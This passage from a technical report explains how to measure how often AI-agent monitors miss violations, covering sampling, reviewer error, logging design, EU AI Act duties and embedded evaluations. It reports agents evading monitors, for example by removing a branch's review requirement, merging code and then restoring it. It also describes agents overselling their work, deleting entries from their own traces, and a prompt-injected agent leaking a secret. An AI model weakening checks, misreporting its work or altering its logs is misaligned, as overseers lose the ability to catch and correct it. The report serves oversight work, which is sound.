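In the invented deployment's risk-based sample, each of the 2,000 high-score reviews represents 5 actions and each of the 1,000 low-score reviews represents 985, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,020. For setting an upper limit on the number of misses across all actions, the 3,000 reviews were therefore little more useful than the 1,000 in the low-score group.

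Dobi and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5 percent were violations, and 10,000 draws.

| Exponent on the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

Moderate use of the score nearly halved the width of the interval. With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was wider than without the score because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated the result. The effective sample size fell to about 1 percent of the draws. In production, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

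When the researchers made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value, but the interval widened by up to 63 percent. An outdated score therefore made the estimate less precise but did not bias it. The effective sample size barely changed even though the interval widened, so they recommend also tracking how many violations each sample contains.

### Errors by the reviewers

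All of these estimates assume the reviewers' labels are correct. When violations are rare, wrongly labeling a few harmless actions as violations distorts the estimates far more than overlooking some violations.

Let *r* be the share of true violations that the reviewer recognises, *f* the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly labels as violations, and *p* the true prevalence among the items under review. The measured prevalence is then

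measured prevalence = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1 percent of views violate. If the labelling model flags 90 percent of violations and 0.1 percent of harmless views, the measured prevalence is 0.19 percent, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged views are harmless.

At the same false alarm rate, reviewers in the invented company's audit would mislabel about 30 harmless actions as violations in a sample of 30,000 allowed actions. Scaled up to all allowed actions, those errors would look like 995 misses, so a monitor that missed nothing would appear to miss 71 percent of violations.

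Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to reverse the error when *r* and *f* are known:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In Pinterest's example, the correction gives (0.19 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1) ≈ 0.001, which recovers the prevalence of 0.1 percent. But *f* is hard to estimate precisely enough. If a company tested its reviewers on 3,000 harmless items and they mislabelled 3, *f* could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.29 percent, and the corrected prevalence anywhere from zero to 0.19 percent. Pinterest therefore spends most of its checking effort on harmless items, and it applies the correction only if *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

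Reviewing only the apparent violations a second time is a safeguard that takes less work, since perhaps 33 of 30,000 reviewed actions would need it. Pinterest similarly relabels the same items when its measured prevalence jumps, and sends the most influential ones to specialists.

Rechecking only the apparent violations cannot find the ones that the first reviewer missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an idea of how many those may be. Two people separately checked 80 conversations with an ordering agent for defects and agreed on 72. Because defects were rare, they would have agreed on 74 percent by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. One reviewer flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

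If the eight shared cases were also real defects, there were at least 15 defective conversations, and one careful reviewer found at most 9 of them. If a company's reviewers recognise 60 percent of violations, 3,000 reviews that found no violations would be consistent with up to about 1,660 misses instead of 995, and with a miss rate of up to 81 percent.

### A gate that flagged nothing

A company could try to avoid reviewing allowed actions by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the monitor itself. It would treat the monitor as the error-prone reviewer, take *r* and *f* from a test set, and use them to correct the share of actions that the monitor blocks.

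Zhang and colleagues describe a case where this is impossible. Their company, Lumivate, runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automatic gate passes or fails each test conversation. The gate flagged none of 100 simulated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand's agent, but a person who read all the transcripts confirmed 23 separate defects.

With no flags, the measured prevalence is zero. If the gate sometimes raises false alarms, the formula gives a negative result. If it never does, the formula gives 0/*r*, which is zero for any catch rate *r* above zero. If *r* is also zero, as 0 catches among 23 defects would suggest, the formula divides zero by zero, and the data would look the same whether the agent made no mistakes or made them constantly.

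The gate failed because it flagged a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded each conversation, but nobody had connected its grades to the gate. In a larger set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate again flagged none. Those notes would have made a useful risk score for an audit.

The correction can fail even when the monitor flags violations, because *r* and *f* may differ between agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of successes on the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only 18 to 48 percent on the longest runs. A correction based on short runs would be badly wrong for an agent that works for hours.

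In their own test with four partly simulated agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people review a random sample of each agent's work kept the average error below 0.3 points.

When violations are rare, even a small difference in *f* between agents matters. If *f* is 0.1 percent on the test set but 0.2 percent in use, and the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, the corrected estimate is about 0.21 percent.

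### Screening every transcript with a model

A language model can read far more than people can, so a company might have one review every allowed action, or every session, regardless of the monitor's decision. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, shows what such a review found in 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work.

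Claude Opus 5 read each full transcript and followed a written procedure to check for two kinds of misconduct. One was overselling, in which the agent misrepresents how complete or well tested its work is. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. In one example, an agent removed the review requirement from a shared branch, merged its code and then restored the requirement.

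| | Sessions | Any monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own sessions. Most of it would not appear in a log of blocks, because an agent can falsely report that tests passed without attempting anything a permission monitor would stop.

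The rates depend on how well the model judged. Transluce refined the model's instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, mainly to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it. This step could remove severe cases but not add any that the first model had overlooked. Transluce also found that lies by omission were harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something never happened.

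Human reviews of a random sample can correct such a screen without anyone having to know the model's error rates. Count each action as 1 if the model flags it and 0 if it does not, and then

estimated misses = model's total + sum over reviewed actions of ((human label − model's label) / inclusion probability)

Suppose a model reads the invented company's 995,000 allowed actions and flags 1,200. People check 300 of the 1,200 and find that 225 are harmless. Each of those 225 represents four flagged actions, so the correction subtracts 900 from 1,200 and leaves 300. People also check 3,000 of the 993,800 actions that the model did not flag, and find no misses. The estimate is 300 misses, a miss rate of 43 percent.

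Ameur and colleagues use a version in which a statistical model predicts each label. The estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, because the human reviews correct for prediction errors. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise.

A team still has to sample the actions that the screen cleared. Even after 3,000 clean reviews, there could still be about 994 further misses among those actions, which would make the miss rate 76 percent. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, says that a team can check a classifier's flags by hand but cannot feasibly read the 99.9 percent of transcripts that are not flagged, and that even a large sample of those would reveal few cases.

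### The audit as a second list

A random audit also fixes the overlap method, which failed because two monitors tend to catch the same violations. Epidemiologists call this an anchor stream design. The first list can come from any source, however unrepresentative. The second is a random sample of the whole population, so being on the first list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the second.

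Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, applied this method to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported that the cancer had returned in 83 of them. The researchers drew 200 patients at random and had specialists read their medical records. The cancer had returned in 31 of the 200, and the hospitals had reported only 14 of those. The hospitals had also mistakenly reported a return in 3 other patients in the sample.

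The estimate adds the genuine cases on the first list to the cases it missed, scaled up from the sample:

total cases = precision of the first list × its length + (new cases in the sample / sampling rate)

- Of the 17 reported patients in the sample, 14 were genuine, so the precision is 82 percent and the hospitals' 83 reports contain about 68 genuine cases.
- The sample included 183 of the 946 patients without a report, or 19.3 percent, and found 17 cases among them. That scales up to about 88.
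- The total is about 156, with a 95 percent interval from 119 to 199.

By this estimate, the hospitals' reports missed 88 of 156 cases, or 56 percent. The researchers needed a full list of patients to sample from and medical records to read, but they didn't need a record of the patients whom hospitals had considered and found healthy. A block-only log can therefore serve as the first list.

Chapman's overlap formula gave 178 for the same data because it counted the false reports as cases. The random sample alone gave 160, with a wider interval. One simulation had 100 true cases among 1,000 people and a 10 percent sample. The anchor stream estimate averaged 99 and typically varied by 24, while the estimate from the sample alone typically varied by 29.

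A company that has reviewed all its blocks already knows the precision, so the formula becomes 400 plus the weighted misses, which is the Begg-Greenes calculation again. The anchor stream improves on the Lincoln-Petersen formula because it does not have to estimate how many violations the monitor caught. If the company sampled a tenth of all actions and happened to draw 34 of the 400 caught violations instead of the expected 40, along with 10 misses, Lincoln-Petersen would estimate 518 violations in total. The anchor stream would still give 400 + 10 / 0.1 = 500.

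Random sampling makes the selection of actions independent of the monitor, but the labels may not be. If a language model labels the sample and overlooks the same disguised commands as the monitor, the estimate will exclude those misses, as would an estimate based on the overlap of two monitors. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that specialists read the records without error. Reviewers may not be able to judge an agent's transcript with that much certainty.

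### Ambiguous labels

For *Misalignment classifiers*, researchers examined 25 transcripts that their classifier had flagged as intentional misconduct. They agreed with 6, rejected 5 and could not settle the other 14, so the classifier's precision was between 24 and 80 percent, depending on how one counts the unsettled cases. Intent is particularly hard to judge from a transcript, but consent and severity can be hard to judge too. Transluce describes an agent that repeatedly overrode a branch's protection while the user kept asking for more changes, which may have meant that the user approved. Transluce also could not always tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered.

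Transluce's judge marks a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly. A company could use the same third category and report the miss rate with and without those cases counted as violations. Suppose the reviewers of the 2,000 high-score actions had found 30 ambiguous cases besides the 40 clear violations. Counting the ambiguous cases as violations would raise the estimated misses from 199 to 348 and the miss rate from 33 to 47 percent.

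The reviewers have to apply the same rule to the blocks. If 200 of the 4,600 blocks they classed as false alarms were equally ambiguous, the monitor would have 600 catches under the broader definition, and the miss rate would be 37 percent. A reviewer who knows the monitor blocked an action may be more likely to call it a violation, so it helps to hide the monitor's decision and mix blocked and allowed actions.

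### Harm spread over several actions

Some violations can't be recognized from a single action. An agent might copy customer records into a project folder, which its task permits, and publish the folder an hour later. Whether publishing the folder is a violation depends on the earlier copying.

Lumivate's reviewers found many defects of this kind. In one test, a customer with items already in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. In another, the customer asked several questions about coffee and then told the agent to confirm an order it had proposed three turns earlier. A reviewer who saw only the agent's last reply could not have judged either case. The automatic judge caught such problems less often when it had to consider more of the conversation.

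Reviewers therefore need to read the session around an action, so a company may do better to sample whole sessions. Suppose the invented company ran 50,000 sessions that month, with an average of 20 actions each. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would cover about 60,000 actions. If none of those sessions contained a missed violation, at most about 50 sessions in the month would contain one. The number of misses could be higher than 50, since one session can have several.

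Reading 60,000 actions sampled individually would give a similar limit of 50 misses, but reviewers might have to open most of the month's sessions to understand those actions.

Some companies may instead sample individual actions and then review the whole session containing each one. Longer sessions are then more likely to be reviewed, so each missed violation should be weighted by one divided by its session's chance of review. If each action has a 0.3 percent chance of selection, a session with 5 actions has a 1.5 percent chance of review and a session with 100 actions has a 26 percent chance. A missed violation should therefore count about 67 times if found in the short session and about 4 times if found in the long one.

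Sessions may not be independent either. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases that Transluce found, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. An interval that treats each session as independent will be too narrow when so many cases come from one person's projects.

Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between agents in 18.8 percent of runs. Treating each project as one unit reduced that to 3.5 percent. An audit of agents can similarly calculate its interval from differences between users or projects, which usually means sampling more of them and reading fewer sessions from each.

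## What to log so that the miss rate can be measured

A company can measure its monitor's miss rate without logging everything its agents do. It can start from the block-only log and add a few kinds of record, some of which cost very little. Each row in this table includes the records from the rows above it.

| Record added | What the company can now estimate | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions, reviewed (the starting point) | Precision | Every rate that involves allowed actions |
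| A count of all actions | Share of actions blocked; false alarm rate, if violations are rare | Prevalence and miss rate |
| Actions exempt from checking | Share of actions that reach the monitor | Share of violations that reach it |
| Every monitor's verdict and score | Ratio of two monitors' catch rates and a minimum miss rate, once reviewers check what either flagged | Miss rate, unless the monitors are independent |
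| A random sample of allowed actions, kept in full with inclusion probabilities | Nothing more until someone reviews it | Miss rate |
| Review labels for the sample | Miss rate, prevalence and coverage, with intervals | Violations the reviewers cannot recognise |
| Later incidents, linked to the action | Some of the reviewers' errors; the harm that known misses did | Harm that nobody notices |

### From a count to a label

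The count has to come from a point that every action passes through. Theodoro simulated a counter that numbers actions at a gateway and used gaps in the numbering to estimate how many records were missing. When the logs lost records one at a time, the estimate's 95 percent interval contained the true total in 94 percent of simulations. When one action in 20 bypassed the gateway and received no number, the interval contained the true total in only 0.2 percent of simulations.

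The invented company's billing counter totals 1,000,000 actions. Suppose a record of exemptions shows that 700,000 of them were file reads and edits that never went to the monitor. The monitor therefore judged only 300,000 actions, and its 4,600 false alarms are about 1.5 percent of the harmless actions it judged, not 0.46 percent. The company also knows that 30 percent of actions reached the monitor, but it doesn't yet know what share of violations reached it.

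Logging a score for each judged action is more useful than logging a yes or no, because the company can later work out what a stricter threshold would have blocked. Datadog's monitor has a sensitivity setting that runs from 0, the strictest, to 1, and Matsuzaki tested it at 0.85. An operator who stored only the verdicts at 0.85 could not tell what a setting of 0.7 would have caught.

The simplest way to draw the audit sample is to select whole sessions when they start. The software hashes each session identifier and keeps the full record if the hash falls in the lowest 3 percent of the possible range. The monitor's decisions cannot affect the selection, and the session's early steps remain available to reviewers. Sampling by risk score takes more storage because the scores arrive later, so the company has to keep every full record for a few days before it can draw the sample and delete the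 rest.

In both cases the log should store the chance of selection with each record. Engineers will also want to add sessions that look interesting, and the log should mark these separately because their chance of selection is unknown. A reviewer who mistook one for a random draw at 3 percent would count it as about 33 sessions.

Labeling the sampled actions then gives an estimate of the miss rate. If the log also records exemptions, the labels show how many misses were exempt from review and how many the monitor wrongly allowed. Suppose the monitor blocked 400 violations and the audit estimates that it missed another 100, of which 60 were exempt and 40 were judged and allowed. The monitor then judged 440 of the 500 violations, so its coverage is 88 percent. A better monitor with the same exemptions could prevent at most 40 of the misses.

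An incident discovered months later helps measure the miss rate only if someone can trace it to an action. The log therefore needs an identifier that also appears in the affected system's records, such as a database's record of who deleted a table. The company can then check whether the action was exempt, whether a monitor judged it, and whether a reviewer had labelled it harmless. The last case will be uncommon, because a 3 percent sample contains few of the actions that cause incidents.

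### Running a second monitor silently

In many systems, a second monitor judges only what the first one allowed, so the two never catch the same violation. If monitor B worked this way behind monitor A, it would not judge the 240 violations that both would otherwise have caught, and the company could not calculate the overlap estimate or the ratio of the two catch rates.

The company can recover those verdicts by having B also judge the 5,000 actions that A blocked, without acting on B's verdicts. That adds 0.5 percent to B's workload. Nobody has to wait for the result, so B can run minutes or hours later. *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a tool that Google Cloud already sells for measuring quality in this way. The tool scores records of live agents asynchronously, with metrics that the operator can define.

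B must not see that A blocked the action. After a block, the session's transcript contains the denial and its reason, and a language model that reads them will tend to agree. The log therefore has to preserve the input as it was just before A's decision.

In Matsuzaki's demonstration, blocking was switched off and the monitor checked each step, so it recorded six verdicts on one attack. It passed the user's request and the call that fetched the GitHub issue, then flagged the issue's text, the call for the secret, the secret itself and the final answer. If blocking had been on, the monitor would have withheld the issue's text, the agent would probably never have asked for the secret, and the last three verdicts would not exist. With blocking off, however, the agent did leak the secret, which was a dummy. In a live deployment, one monitor should therefore keep blocking while the others log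 their verdicts without blocking.

Monitors with several stages need the same treatment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for the company's internal agents, from probes that read a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If a layer forwards only the cases it flags as suspicious, later layers cannot reveal what it missed. Also forwarding a random one in 1,000 of the cases it clears would fix that, as long as the log records which cases were chosen at random. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates the system.

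### Failed checks, overrides and versions

The log should distinguish a failed check from one that found nothing. Matsuzaki's sample code for a detection-only mode returns two yes-or-no values, for whether the guardrail intervened and whether it detected anything. Both are "no" for harmless text, but they are also "no" if the call to the guardrail fails or the developer never configured one. An hour-long outage would therefore be logged as an hour of harmless actions. The log needs at least four outcomes: flagged, cleared, failed and not checked.

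Overrides cause a similar loss. Most operators let a list of trusted destinations, a minimum confidence or a user's approval override a monitor's verdict. Suppose A flagged 430 of the month's 500 violations, and a list of trusted destinations then released 30 of them. A log of final decisions would show 400 blocks, and the other 100 violations would all count as misses, although A recognised 30 of them. The company might buy a better monitor in response, or be puzzled that A misses 14 percent of violations in tests and 20 percent in use. The log should store the original verdict, the rule or person that changed it, and the final outcome in separate fields. A person's approval needs its own value, because it can make the action permissible, whereas a match on a list usually cannot.

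If each record includes the monitor's version, the miss rate can be estimated separately for each version. Suppose a new prompt went live halfway through the month, and the old version missed 25 of 250 violations while the new one missed 75 of 250. The miss rate rose from 10 percent to 30 percent, but the month's total would be 100 misses out of 500 violations, or 20 percent. Without the version in each record, even an audit that found every miss would not show that the update tripled the miss rate.

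The monitor's model, prompt, threshold, exemptions, trusted destinations and policy all affect what it allows. Any of these can change, and users can edit some of them. The software can compute a short fingerprint of the whole configuration and attach it to every verdict. Review labels also need a version, because reviewers who follow a stricter policy will find more misses with the same monitor.

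### Identifiers and batch scripts

To learn whether agents give up after a block, the company has to connect each retry to the original attempt. The session identifier helps, but a session may contain several unrelated blocks. The program that runs the agent can attach the identifier of the last block to the actions that follow it, and a reviewer can then decide whether a later action had the same goal as the blocked one.

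Ordinary software, not the model, should assign these identifiers. In Theodoro's live test, the client library stamped each request with identifiers that the model's output could not affect. Duplicate records can distort the estimate as much as missing ones. When Theodoro duplicated one line in 20 in all three logs of an earlier test, the share of 95 percent intervals that contained the true number of actions fell to 9 percent.

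A single identifier can also cover many actions. An agent that writes a script to delete 50 files makes one tool call, so a log of tool calls has one line for all 50 deletions. If one of the files was off limits, the violation is hard to find, and the company's total of 1,000,000 actions is also too low. Agents given a tool that batches actions may use it for nearly everything. In Theodoro's tests, one model ran 86 percent of its 1,283 actions through a batch tool, and a second model ran 97 percent.

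Theodoro's estimates for the first model were inaccurate when no log listed the individual actions, but they became accurate again when each action inside the scripts had its own record. A company can get such records from the systems that carry out the work, such as a database's list of deleted rows, if each entry includes the identifier of the tool call that caused it.

### A budget for the invented deployment

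At this scale, storing the records costs much less than paying people to read them. A short record of each action, with its identifiers, verdict, score and versions, might take 500 bytes, or half a gigabyte for 1,000,000 actions. Full records of all 50,000 sessions would take 50 gigabytes at one megabyte each.

Suppose the true number of misses is 100 a month, so the miss rate is 20 percent, and reviewing one action takes three minutes. The intervals in this table are what the company would get if reviewers found the expected number of misses, rounded to a whole number. The last column is the time the company would need to detect that the miss rate had doubled to 40 percent.

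| Allowed actions reviewed a month | Hours of review | Expected misses found | 95% interval for the miss rate | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.3 | 0–71% | about 30 months |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1 | 1–58% | about 9 months |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 5–42% | about 3 months |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 11–31% | about 1 month |

The first row's option would need roughly one full-time reviewer and the third's would need ten. If the company chose the third, it would keep short records of all 1,000,000 actions, full records of 1,500 randomly drawn sessions (about 30,000 actions), and the blocked actions with their context.

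The times in the last column are based on the company raising an alert when the number of misses it finds reaches a set threshold. With 30,000 reviews a month, it expects to find about 9 misses in three months at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate. With a threshold of 15, it has about an 80 percent chance of noticing the change and a 4 percent chance of a false alert. This assumes the old rate is known, but if the company had to estimate it from the same kind of audit, it would need about six months of reviews before the change and six after.

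Few monitors stay the same for that long. A company that updates its monitor every month could spend ten salaries on reviews and still not know whether any one update had doubled the miss rate. It would do better to test each update on known violations and use the audit to check the average miss rate over a longer period. Pooling three months would narrow the interval in the third row to about 10 to 32 percent, but that interval would apply only to the average across the versions used in those months.

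All of these figures would be worse if misses clustered in a few sessions. If misses always came in pairs, for example, the company would need about twice as many reviews for the same precision.

The company currently spends 250 hours reviewing all 5,000 blocks. It could instead review a random 1,000 and spend the other 200 hours reviewing allowed actions. The sample would give an estimate of 400 catches, give or take 75. With 100 misses, an error of that size would move the miss rate from 20 percent to only 17 or 24 percent, a much smaller effect than that of the uncertainty in the number of misses.

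A risk score can help the company notice an increase in misses sooner. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 9,950 allowed actions with the highest scores, and each month one reviewer reads 2,000 of those actions and 1,000 of the rest. The reviewer would find about 16 misses a month in the high-score group, or about 32 if misses doubled, so the company would have a more than nine in ten chance of noticing the change within a month. This works only if the new misses also have high scores. If an update added 100 low-scoring misses, the reviewer would find a low-scoring miss in only about one month in nine.

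### Privacy, retention and keeping only the label

Most people whose sessions are reviewed have done nothing wrong, and some customers will refuse review. Their sessions cannot be selected, so the estimate covers only the customers who agreed. The company can still compare the two groups' action counts and block rates, which would reveal a large difference in how they use their agents. If a customer deletes a session after it is selected but before it is reviewed, the log should record it as missing, because counting it as harmless would lower the estimated miss rate.

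One alternative is to judge each session when it ends and keep only the verdict. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Anthropic. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It returns a compact label that covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. The label takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

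On Claude Fable 5, these labels flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94 percent of those that the stronger classifier gave high priority, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The 78 percent measures agreement with another model, not a catch rate, because the stronger classifier also misses some cases. The method detects harmful requests by users, not agents that exceed their permissions.

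Still, the figures indicate what would happen if a company kept only labels. At the same rates, labels on the invented company's 995,000 allowed actions would flag 78 of the 100 misses and about 9,950 harmless actions. If the company counted every flag as a miss, it would report a miss rate of 96 percent. To correct for the labeling errors, people would have to check actions while the text was still available.

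As a workable compromise, the company can have people review the random sample within a few weeks and then delete the text. It keeps the label, the category of violation, the inclusion probability and the versions of the monitor and the policy. Without the text, it can't relabel old actions under a new policy or settle an ambiguous case later. To check its reviewers' work, it could keep the text of the violations they found and of a small random share of the actions they called harmless.

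Short retention also limits what a company can learn from later incidents. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 break-in among its cybersecurity exercises until August. A company that deleted transcripts after six months would no longer have had the record by then.

### Technical conventions for guardrail records

A company that uses monitors from several vendors needs their records in a common format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software emits about how it is running. It records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and named attributes.

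OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for agents' operations. Its status was still "Development" in April 2026, so its field names could change. OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions now have their own repository, which is worth checking before building on the old pages.

OpenInference, a separate set of conventions, has a span type for guardrails. *GUARDRAIL Spans* (2026) requires only one attribute, the label that identifies the span as a guardrail check. It lists the content checked and the result as common but optional attributes. A product can therefore follow the convention without recording what the guardrail decided. For an audit, the company would have to make both attributes mandatory in its own systems and add the score, the configuration's fingerprint, any override and the inclusion probability.

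Default settings can also leave prompts and responses out of the log. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* lets software capture them but requires an option to turn this off, partly because users may enter personal information. In OpenTelemetry's software for recording calls to OpenAI's models, the operator has to switch capture on, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Both rules protect users' privacy, but a company can still capture content for a random 3 percent of sessions if it makes the decision session by session and stores the probability in the log.

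### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logs, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that other safety laws cover. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

In the text published in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and overseeing its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation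 that uses the system.

None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

The three articles do not mention monitors' verdicts or distinguish allowed actions from blocked ones. But a log of blocks alone would be hard to reconcile with Article 12, because an action that a monitor wrongly allowed is the kind of event that may present a risk. Technical standards could settle whether allowed actions must be logged. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management,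 and European Parliament Research lists the rest as in development.

Where the Act is more specific, it comes close to requiring a log of positives. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 12 requires logs to include, among other things, the input data for searches that led to a match, but not for searches that found nobody. A log that met only this minimum would include the false matches but not the data needed to find people the system had failed to recognise.

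None of the three articles requires a random sample, inclusion probabilities or review labels, so a company could comply with all of them and still not know its monitor's miss rate.

### Claims for evaluators inside developers to test

Outside evaluators may soon ask for more than the law requires. In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI developers committed to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify each of the developer's own safety claims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents and lead to detailed public reports at least quarterly.

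In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, applied Apollo's approach to monitors and proposed six claims. The first three are:

1. Coverage: the developer has monitors in every context in which it deploys agents internally.
2. Capability: if a rogue internal deployment occurred, in which an agent ran inside the developer's systems outside its control, the monitors would detect it.
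3. Trust: the monitors are trusted.

The proposal leaves out sandboxes and monitors that block. It is about whether people would notice an agent that subverted a monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. In the first claim, "coverage" refers to contexts, not to the share of violations that reach a monitor.

Each claim needs different evidence from the log. A single action in a context where no monitor ran would disprove the first, and a complete record of agents' actions could reveal one. Agents must not be able to alter that record. Theodoro cites an earlier study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

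A random audit cannot test the second claim, because rogue deployments should be so rare that even 100,000 reviews a month would almost never include one. Evaluators would have to stage them instead, and the log should record what happened to each staged case at every step, including any override that discarded a correct verdict.

Trust is a particular concern because developers often build their monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out. Such a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it watches. Evaluators could test for this by silently running a monitor built on another developer's model over the same actions and having people review the disagreements. This would reveal some of the first monitor's misses, but not those that both monitors share.

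Apollo Research has begun to try out this kind of access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. They will examine, among other things, whether agents deployed internally try to subvert the company's controls. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work, so readers should be able to learn which records the evaluators could not inspect.
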